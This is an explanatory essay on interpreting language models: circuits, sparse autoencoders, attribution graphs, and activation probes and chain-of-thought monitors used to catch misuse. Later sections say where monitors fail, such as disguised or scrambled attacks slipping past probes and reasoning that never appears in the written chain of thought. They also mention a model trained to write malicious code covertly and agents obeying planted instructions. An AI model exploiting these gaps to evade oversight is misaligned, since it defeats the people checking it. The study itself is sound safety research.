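The poor result for basic attribution patching also complicates the argument from the chip. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had unusually small gradients, perhaps from training the models until they passed every swap, so the method may have failed because of how they built the test. When they set activations to zero instead of swapping them, parts outside the supposed circuits sometimes affected the output, so the "known" answers may not be entirely correct.

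Each of these models performs only one small task, and Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, which became a popular way to look for concepts inside language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) tries to provide known answers for real language models by planting a chosen algorithm in an existing one. The planted algorithms did not work consistently on inputs unlike those in training, so the model may not have learned exactly the intended algorithm.

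A perfect score on InterpBench would mean finding the right connections, but the tester would still have to work out what they compute. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) aims to do this by turning a transformer back into a program.

### What would count as understanding

People who explain networks by their circuits want to know which parts do what. One model in InterpBench has a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2, an early language model. Given "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", the model should predict "Ann". One part detects the name that appears twice, a second passes this information on, and a third raises the probability of every name except the repeated one. If this account is right, the model will have trouble choosing between Ann and Tom without the first part.

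Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that such accounts can ever cover a whole network that performs complex tasks. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining the network by its architecture, its learning rule and its objective (the quantity that training improves), and they suggest that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work.

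Their main argument is that compressing a whole network into a short description would leave out most of the facts it stores, so the description would perform badly. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, even though it has 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. The world is also full of facts that don't follow from one another, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A network that has learned such facts has to store them somewhere.

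The same reasoning applies to brains. The human genome contains at most 6 billion bits. Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse in the rat hippocampus can store 4.7 bits. If a human brain has 100 trillion synapses that can each store that much, together they can hold nearly 80,000 times as much information as the genome. The genome could not specify the strength of each synapse individually, so if the synapses do carry that much information, most of it must come from experience or chance.

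This is a good reason not to expect a short and complete description, but the recipe cannot replace an account of the circuits. Two models with the same architecture, learning rule and objective will behave differently if one trains on French and the other on German. We cannot work out from the recipe alone what a particular unit does, or what will happen if someone switches it off. Adding the training data would let us grow a similar network, but we would still need to interpret it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) likewise requires a faithful summary in its definition of reverse engineering.

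Lillicrap and Kording accept that simplified models of what a brain computes can be useful, for example for predicting eye movements. They also allow that someone may find a language for describing trained networks compactly. As a demanding test, they suggest using that language to write a powerful network directly, without training. Lindsay is more hopeful and thinks it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of every weight and activation. If extensive work on artificial networks fails to find one, she says, neuroscientists should take that as a finding about their own goals.

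Some networks certainly have a short description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives the example of a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose wiring confines its activity to six dimensions. The processor also had a short description, because people wrote its design before they built it, so the methods were at fault when they failed to find it. If the same methods failed on a trained network, the reason could also be that no short description exists.

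However, training sometimes produces a compact solution. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network for a long time seems only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly starts answering new ones correctly. The network's measured complexity typically falls at the same time, as though it had replaced many stored answers with a general rule.

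## A language model with every weight and activation available

Nobody designed the circuits inside a large language model, so researchers cannot check an explanation of them against a blueprint, as Jonas and Kording could with their processor. Otherwise, they have nearly everything that neuroscientists lack. Chris Olah, one of the first researchers to attempt a systematic account of the inner workings of artificial networks, listed the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same units the next day. They have the weights as well as the wiring, and they can silence a unit, hold it at a chosen value or edit a single connection. Colleagues elsewhere can study the same network, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it.

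Two more of his advantages apply mainly to networks that process images. These networks reuse the same weights across the whole picture, so the early layers of InceptionV1, for example, have only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Researchers can also start with random noise and adjust it until it activates a unit strongly. If the result is a complete dog's head and not just an ear, the unit responds to the complete head. This is harder with text, because nobody can turn one word gradually into another.

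Olah cites a case in which Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large part of a network from scratch and spliced it into a model. This is a partial version of the test Lillicrap and Kording proposed, which is to write a powerful network without training it. Nobody has come close to writing a whole language model this way.

### Storing the record

The lists of numbers that pass between the example model's 80 layers take up 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 petabytes for a billion tokens of text, compared with 2 petabytes for the MICrONS images of mouse cortex. Including the feedforward units would bring the model's record to about 5.9 petabytes. The model processes a billion tokens in only 250 training steps.

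Researchers do not have to store all these activations, because they can recompute any of them from the text and the weights. A neuroscientist with 2 petabytes of images of a mouse brain cannot recompute the mouse's neural activity from them. Running the model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Eight chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would process the billion tokens in about 12 hours.

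Missing data therefore cannot be the reason why most of what the model computes is still unexplained.

### More features than units

The obvious way to start is to examine each unit separately and work out what it responds to. This often works in the image classifier InceptionV1, where Olah and his colleagues identify one unit as a car detector. But many units in language models are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

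One likely cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. Suppose that a network has two units and three features, A, B and C, and gives each feature its own direction:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

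| Active features | Unit 1, unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two units can represent three features without error as long as only one feature is active at a time. When two are active, their readings are too low, and when all three are active, the readings fall to zero. Superposition therefore works well for features that are rarely active together, as is the case for most concepts in text.

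Larger networks have room for many more features. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√8,192, or 0.011. If 100 features are active at once, together they shift the reading of another feature by about 0.011 × √100 = 0.11, which is small compared with a true reading of 1. The example model could therefore carry far more than 8,192 features in each list.

Activations of 0.5 and 0.87 could mean that A and B are both active, or that the network has a fourth feature, D, which points in exactly that direction. Better recording cannot settle this, because an observer who knows both numbers perfectly still has to find out which features the network uses.

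It is uncertain how much of the confusion in real models comes from superposition. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that single units may be polysemantic even in a network with random weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder computes

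z = f(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

Here z lists how active each feature is, f replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are offsets. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, so x̂ is the activations rebuilt from the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises using many features. Chen and colleagues used nearly the same formula to find a few connections among many candidate neurons. They knew which neurons each light pattern stimulated, whereas the autoencoder has to learn its dictionary from the data. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the k largest values in z. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies this variant to a transformer trained on brain recordings.

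The penalty can favor features that the network does not use. Suppose λ is 0.1 and A and B are both active with strength 1. Describing this with A and B adds 0.2 to the loss, but using a single feature D adds only 0.1. If A stands for French and B for legal language, and the two often occur together, training may create a feature for French legal documents that the network never uses as a single feature.

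Researchers also have to choose the dictionary's size. Heap and colleagues mostly set the number of features to 64 times the model's width, with 32 active at a time. At that ratio, a dictionary for one layer of the example model would have 524,288 features. Dictionaries for all 80 layers would contain about 690 billion numbers, roughly ten times as many as the model itself.

Even large dictionaries leave a remainder, x − x̂, that has no interpretation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a related kind of dictionary. For a small 18-layer model, 10 million features left a normalised error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic commercial model, 30 million features left 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues call the mechanisms hidden in this remainder "dark matter".

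The features still need labels. There are too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually give a language model texts on which a feature is active and have it write a description. They then test the description. In one test, a language model is given the description and passages with certain tokens marked, and it classifies whether the marked tokens fit the description. If its classifications are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

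Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores mean what people think they mean. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies cannot predict text, but in many settings their features scored about as well as those from the trained models. As a control, the team fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input, and the resulting features scored close to chance.

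The most likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since most passages don't contain any given word, and a random network largely preserves this sparsity. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing.

The features of trained models can still be informative. In smaller models, the scores did differ between trained and random networks, and another measure showed a larger difference. In trained models, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while the features of random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that a method has found something the model learned, and that researchers should routinely compare their results with those from a random network. The chip study made no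 such comparison and could have benefited from one.

### Following a single answer through the model

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. To show this, Ameisen and colleagues built a *replacement model*, a copy of the original in which features take the place of the feedforward units. Instead of rebuilding a list of activations, their dictionary takes what goes into the feedforward parts and predicts what comes out. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to every later one:

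predicted output of layer n = W(1→n) × a(1) + W(2→n) × a(2) + … + W(n→n) × a(n)

where a(1) is the list of active features in layer 1, and W(1→n) holds their effects on layer n. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token was the same as the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher.

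A match half of the time is too poor for studying the original, so the team corrects the replacement separately for each prompt. They measure its errors on that prompt, add them back as fixed corrections and copy the original's attention scores. The output then agrees exactly, though partly because of corrections that nobody can interpret. With the attention held fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

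effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

These effects add up to the input to feature t. Drawing every effect as an arrow gives an *attribution graph*, which can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Software removes the least influential parts, typically leaving a tenth of the features and about 80% of the behaviour originally explained. People then manually group features with similar roles.

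*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the whole sentence, or it might first derive Texas from Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

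The team tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it output something other than a capital. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". This swap is the best evidence for the account, because someone who had only memorised the original answer could not have predicted the new one.

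Arithmetic allows a stricter check, since researchers can test a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit from 6 and 9, and the two combine to give 95. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, not the 92 it would have given by adding 6 to 6 in the same way.

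The researchers also mislabelled some of these features at first, when they relied only on examples of text. They thought a feature that detects when a 6 and a 9 are about to be added represented sums ending in 5. They remark that such mistakes must be much more common for features that represent something vague, such as subtly different ways of refusing a request.

### What the graphs leave out

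Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough estimate based on their informal judgement, not a measured success rate. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even there they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The biggest gap in the graphs is attention. They show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the model's answer, "B", mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

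The unexplained corrections can also make up most of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software, disguised by scrambling its letters, and the model refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was one of these corrections, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their suppression was what mattered. For example, familiar names switch off the model's features for declining to answer. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, researchers need to know why those features stayed off.

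Features can be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. The team found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries reduced the error but made the features even more specific.

The replacement model may also produce the right activations through different computations from the original model's. When the team perturbed both models in the same way, the changes one layer later were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's effects on nearby layers than on distant ones, and intervention tests on the original model are essential.

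In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released tools for making such graphs of models with public weights, so others can check the method on models Anthropic did not build.

### Several explanations for the same network

Suppose two people analyze a network that computes XOR ("A or B, but not both"). One reports that the network computes "A or B" and "not both", then combines the results with AND. The other reports that it computes "A without B" and "B without A", then combines the results with OR. Both accounts give the right output for all four inputs, but they disagree about the intermediate steps.

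Perturbing a network does not always identify a single explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. Their XOR network had two hidden layers of three units each, with 18 connections and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible subsets of them. Many different circuits reproduced its output perfectly, and a single circuit allowed several valid interpretations of its units. The team also tested two candidate algorithms with the kind of swap that Gupta and colleagues used to check their known circuits. Both passed perfectly, and each fitted the network in more than one place.

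The team had every weight and activation and tried every relevant intervention, but still could not settle on one explanation because they lacked a standard strict enough to choose between those that survived. Larger networks on harder tasks might leave fewer alternatives, since an explanation would have to fit many more inputs, but nobody can check this exhaustively.

Different networks can also learn the same behaviour in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 small networks learned to report whether they had seen an odd or even number of 1s, and all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A group counted as carrying the answer if it changed the output correctly in over 90% of swaps.

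A machine with two states, "odd" and "even", nevertheless describes the behaviour of all 30, so some of the disagreement between circuits may be harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes this case for language models, where methods for finding circuits can return different sets of parts that carry out the same computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers in the 1990s described some networks as machines that move between states, before circuits became the usual approach.

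The circuits researchers find also depend on how finely they divide the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components, such as whole feedforward layers, with circuits made of single units. The large components recurred across examples of the same task, but mostly the same ones also appeared for unrelated tasks. The single units differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. Neither kind of circuit gives a good description of how a model does one task in general.

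### The cost of searching for circuits

Trying every possible circuit quickly becomes impossible as models grow. *Same behavior, different mechanism* also tested all 16,384 (2¹⁴) subsets of 14 attention heads in GPT-2. The example model's 5,120 heads have about 10¹⁵⁴¹ subsets. Each additional head doubles the number, so faster computers would hardly help. Méloux and colleagues, citing a theoretical analysis by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, call listing all the circuits in a complex model computationally intractable.

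Researchers instead use shortcuts, such as testing components one by one. The running time of the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grows roughly with the square of the number of places examined in the model, so doubling that number makes the work take about four times as long, which is manageable. Such methods can find a circuit that works, but they do not establish that it is the smallest or the only one.

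This intractability rules out listing every circuit in a large model, but finding one good circuit may still be easy. One circuit that responds correctly to intervention may be enough to repair a fault, but it isn't enough to show that the model has no other way to produce some harmful behaviour.

### Networks that are easier to read

If superposition makes ordinary models hard to understand, one solution is to train models that have less of it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections through which it could take part in unrelated computations.

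They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as many parts as they could without hurting performance, fixing each removed part at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

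One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

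A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested. It detects opening brackets, but averages the detections over all the tokens so far instead of adding them up. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, as if the nesting were shallower. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, a prediction that would have been hard to make from its behaviour alone. The model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

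Weight-sparse models, however, are so inefficient to train and run that Gao and colleagues doubt they will ever match the best ordinary models. Increasing the total size improves the tradeoff between ability and interpretability, but the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They also have preliminary results from training sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with small modules that translate between the two, so that the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one.

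*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which is not true of weights in ordinary models.

For ordinary models, an alternative is to split the weights into simpler parts after training. Suppose that a layer has two inputs, two outputs and this table of weights:

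| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 |

The table is the sum of two simpler ones. The first has 2 in every cell, and its output depends only on the sum of the inputs. The second has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and its output depends only on their difference. When both inputs are 1, both outputs are 4 and come entirely from the first table, so an explanation of that case can ignore the second. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies the general idea to finding circuits. But a table can be split in many ways, and choosing the split that reflects how the model works is the same kind of problem as choosing between interpretations.

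### Reading what a model could put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and others at Anthropic published a method that needs no learned dictionary. For every token in the vocabulary, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. To find these directions, the team measures how a very small change in the layer's activations, h, alters the activations at the last layer, and averages over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

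J = average of (change in last layer / change in h)

The *Jacobian lens* multiplies a layer's activations by J, which is averaged across prompts, and then applies the model's usual final step to produce a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because the effect of a change on any one prompt depends on how the model uses the information there.

When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers suppressed everything the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. This suggests that the words reflect something the model uses, rather than just accompanying its computation.

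The lens is also much smaller than the autoencoders. For the example model, it would need one 8,192 by 8,192 table of numbers per layer, or 5.4 billion numbers in all, compared with 690 billion for the autoencoders. *J-Space*, a tutorial on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as imperfect and incomplete. It detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, although they have extensions for longer phrases, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It also misses most of the model's features. Because the lens is designed to find what a model could say, it reveals little about how the model parses a sentence, or about any other process that never comes close to being expressed in words.

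### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about what to aim for, and the most ambitious hope to explain a network completely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, which engineers can turn back into something readable without the original source code. Gao and colleagues also ultimately aim to understand a model's computations fully. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that for decades most people thought it was impossible to see inside these "black boxes", and credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts.

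The circuit for quotation marks shows that a complete account of a small behaviour is possible, at least in a model trained to be readable. Producing such accounts at scale is difficult. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to interpret each circuit by hand. At that rate, a million circuits would take 4,000 person-years, and these circuits were for simple tasks chosen because they looked easy. Language models already label features and could take over much of this work, though Ameisen and colleagues generally found labels written by people more reliable.

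Others think full reverse engineering is the wrong goal, including Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in their 2025 commentary *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. The best argument for this view is Lillicrap and Kording's point that a short account of a network would leave out most of the facts it stores.

A complete account would not have to be short, however. A searchable catalogue of millions of features and circuits could cover a model without anyone holding it all in mind. Whether that would count as understanding depends on what people want to use the catalogue for. Researchers could use it to answer a question about one behaviour, but they would have to think of the question first.

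A third group takes a pragmatic position, described by Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation only has to predict what a model will do or allow people to change it. By that standard, it doesn't matter that several circuits fit the same behaviour, as long as the chosen one gives the right predictions. The swap from Texas to California meets the standard for one prompt. The words found with the Jacobian lens in the model trained to write malicious code could alert an auditor who understood nothing else about the model.

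Incomplete interpretability tools work worst on unusual inputs. The dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained captured very little of how the model handled the scrambled request for malicious software, probably because the dictionary's training text contained little like it. People who try to misuse a model often write prompts like this. An auditor can use an incomplete tool to investigate a warning sign, but an auditor who finds none cannot tell whether the model is harmless or the dictionary missed the relevant features.

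## Reading a language model's activations while it is in use

OpenAI's researchers needed about a day to interpret each circuit in their weight-sparse models. A model in use generates a token every few hundredths of a second, so anything people want to learn from its activations before the reply is sent has to be much simpler than a circuit.

Copying the activations is easy. At 50 tokens a second, the lists that pass between the example model's layers amount to 65 megabytes a second per conversation, less than a hundredth of the data rate for recording every spike in a mouse's brain. It is hard to extract useful information from the activations fast enough to use while the model is running. Researchers usually do this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations.

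### How a probe works

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Experts label a set of prompts as attacks or harmless. The team runs the model on each prompt and saves the activations from a layer near the middle. In the simplest kind of probe, training then fits a list of weights, w, and an offset, b, so that the score

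score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

is high for attacks and low for harmless prompts. The x's are the activations for one token, 8,192 of them in the example model. A standard formula converts the score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If a probe has weights of 2 and −1 and an offset of −0.5, activations of 1 and 0.5 produce a score of 1, which converts to a probability of 0.73. Training changes only the probe, not the model. Once the model is in use, the server computes the score from activations the model has already produced. If the score passes a threshold, software can stop the reply or send the conversation for a closer check.

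The probe also needs a rule for combining the scores of many tokens. Suppose that an attack takes up ten consecutive tokens of a 1,000-token prompt, and that these tokens score 5 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, almost the same as the −1 of an entirely harmless prompt. The maximum is 5, but a single harmless token that scored 5 by mistake would produce the same maximum, and such mistakes are more likely in longer prompts. A compromise is to average every run of ten tokens and take the highest average. The attack still scores 5, while one stray token scores only (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4.

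A probe that runs while the model is writing faces a further problem, because people label whole conversations. Two conversations may begin identically and only one may turn harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a probability of 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's solution, which weights the error at each token t by

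e^(z(t)) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

where z(t) is the average score over the last 16 tokens. A token with a z of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a z of −3. The harmless opening therefore hardly matters, but a confident false alarm matters a great deal.

### The cost of one property and of all of them

The figures in this table were calculated for the example model, not measured. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. The encoder is the half of a sparse autoencoder that converts activations into features.

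| Calculation | Operations per token | Share of a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 140 billion | 100% |
| One probe, one layer | 16,384 | 0.00001% |
| One probe, all 80 layers | 1.3 million | 0.001% |
| 1,000 probes, all 80 layers | 1.3 billion | 0.9% |
| Encoder with a million features, one layer | 16 billion | 12% |
| The same encoder at all 80 layers | 1.3 trillion | 940% |

An encoder feature takes the same amount of compute as a one-layer probe because each is a weighted sum of 8,192 activations. Encoders require a lot of compute because they calculate a million such sums at every layer.

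Even a company willing to pay for this would have trouble using the result. If 32 features are active at each of 80 layers, the encoders produce 2,560 labels per token, or 128,000 a second at 50 tokens a second. Someone would have to decide in advance which labels are important, and software would have to pick them out. Checking for a chosen property takes much less computation than describing everything.

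Measurements on a real server agree fairly well with this arithmetic. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran up to 1,000 monitors beside Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Simple probes at all 42 layers reduced the server's output by 4 to 5%, compared with the predicted 2% or so. Probes that used small neural networks or full autoencoder encoders reduced it by 15 to 20%, and by up to 34% when they also combined information across tokens. The autoencoder encoders had only 16,000 features per layer.

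GateWatch computes only the autoencoder features it needs, an average of 3.8 per monitor, and combines them with logical operations such as AND and OR into a rule that a person can read in full. Monitoring this way reduced output by only 2 to 3%. GateWatch's average accuracy on 24 tasks was 80.5%, compared with 83.8% for the best ordinary probes. It could choose features from every layer and token, an advantage over the ordinary probes, which used only the last token at one layer.

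### Probes at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on unfamiliar ones, including long prompts and disguised attacks. The long prompts were mostly program code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Some had a harmful request inserted in them. For the disguised attacks, a language model rewrote each request as part of a story.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
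|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Probe, learned weighting of tokens | 10% | 88% | 0% | 43% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 10% | 0% | 82% | 39% |
| Probe, highest ten-token average | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |

The simple probe would have looked adequate in tests on short prompts alone. Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The team chose the probe with the ten-token average for further tests. It missed 42% of the disguised attacks, but its overall error was only 2.6% because the team counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

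That weighting makes sense when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a probe that catches 91% of attacks and flags 0.7% of harmless prompts would catch 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms per million prompts. Companies therefore use probes mainly to decide which prompts to examine further. The Google team's probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe's score was least decisive to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty in these results is large. Google has since added probes to the public version of Gemini.

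Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a classifier built on the model's own activations, which added about as much computation as one extra layer, slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25%. The 2026 system reads every layer with a simple probe and sends suspicious conversations to a second classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds roughly 1% to the computation, down from 23.7% for the first version. For a month from December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on its decisions. The probe flagged about 5.5% of the traffic for the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of requests. By February 2026 Anthropic was also adding probes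 for cybersecurity misuse, according to Fortune (2026).

Nobody labels live traffic, so the month's trial could not show how many attacks the system missed. The evidence on that comes from hired testers, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Anthropic also argues that a model's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. The Google results only partly support this. The chosen probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known tricks, compared with 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it missed twice as many of the disguised ones.

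According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI uses probes as the first of four layers of monitoring and sends a random 5% of the activity they clear to an AI reviewer. These random checks partly make up for the lack of labels. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

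Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, try to improve the first check by reusing a small module that many servers already run to predict upcoming tokens. The module can use the whole context with little extra computation, and on multilingual prompts it matched or beat separate safety classifiers with 8 billion parameters.

### From a score to an alarm

A probe can be good at ranking harmful examples above harmless ones and still fail as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict if an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, would obey a malicious instruction planted in the data it read. The probe ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time. But with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. The plan was to include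 at least 40 such cases, so Gao considers the test too small to be conclusive. In two other settings, monitors that combined activations with the visible text caught 64% and 72% of the positive cases at the same false-alarm limit.

Agents make false alarms harder to control because one task gives the monitor many chances to raise one. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

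1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless task has a 40% chance of being flagged at least once in ten checks and a 64% chance in twenty. A company that wants few interrupted tasks therefore has to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate per task, not per check. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that this rate is no higher than 5%. Measuring how many attacks the probe catches requires further testing.

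### What a probe cannot show

A probe detects only what its labels describe. One trained to detect cyberattacks will not reveal that a model is deceiving its user, and researchers cannot label examples of a problem they have not thought of.

A probe also cannot show whether the model uses the information it contains. Suppose that x₁ is 1 for French text and 0 for any other, x₂ is the length of the text, and the model's output is

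0 × x₁ + 3 × x₂

A probe could identify French perfectly from x₁, even though changing x₁ would have no effect on the output. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to alter that information and see how the output changes, as they did when they swapped Texas for California.

Gao makes a related point about hidden intentions with the equation

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Here Y is the property to predict, A is the activations and O is everything the model has read and written so far. The left side is how much A reveals about Y to someone who already knows O. It is zero because the text and the weights determine the activations. Anyone with the text, the weights and enough computing power could in principle make the same prediction without the probe. The probe is still very useful because the model has already done most of the computation, but its success is not evidence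 that the activations contain information about Y beyond what the text and the weights provide.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Monitoring it requires no labelled examples, and a reader may notice a problem that nobody had listed in advance. But the text is one of the model's outputs and may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

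It is also a very small part of what the model computes. If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, each written token carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits, while the activations that pass between the example model's layers for that token take up 10.5 million bits. Attention lets later tokens draw on these activations directly, so information can affect the answer without appearing in the text.

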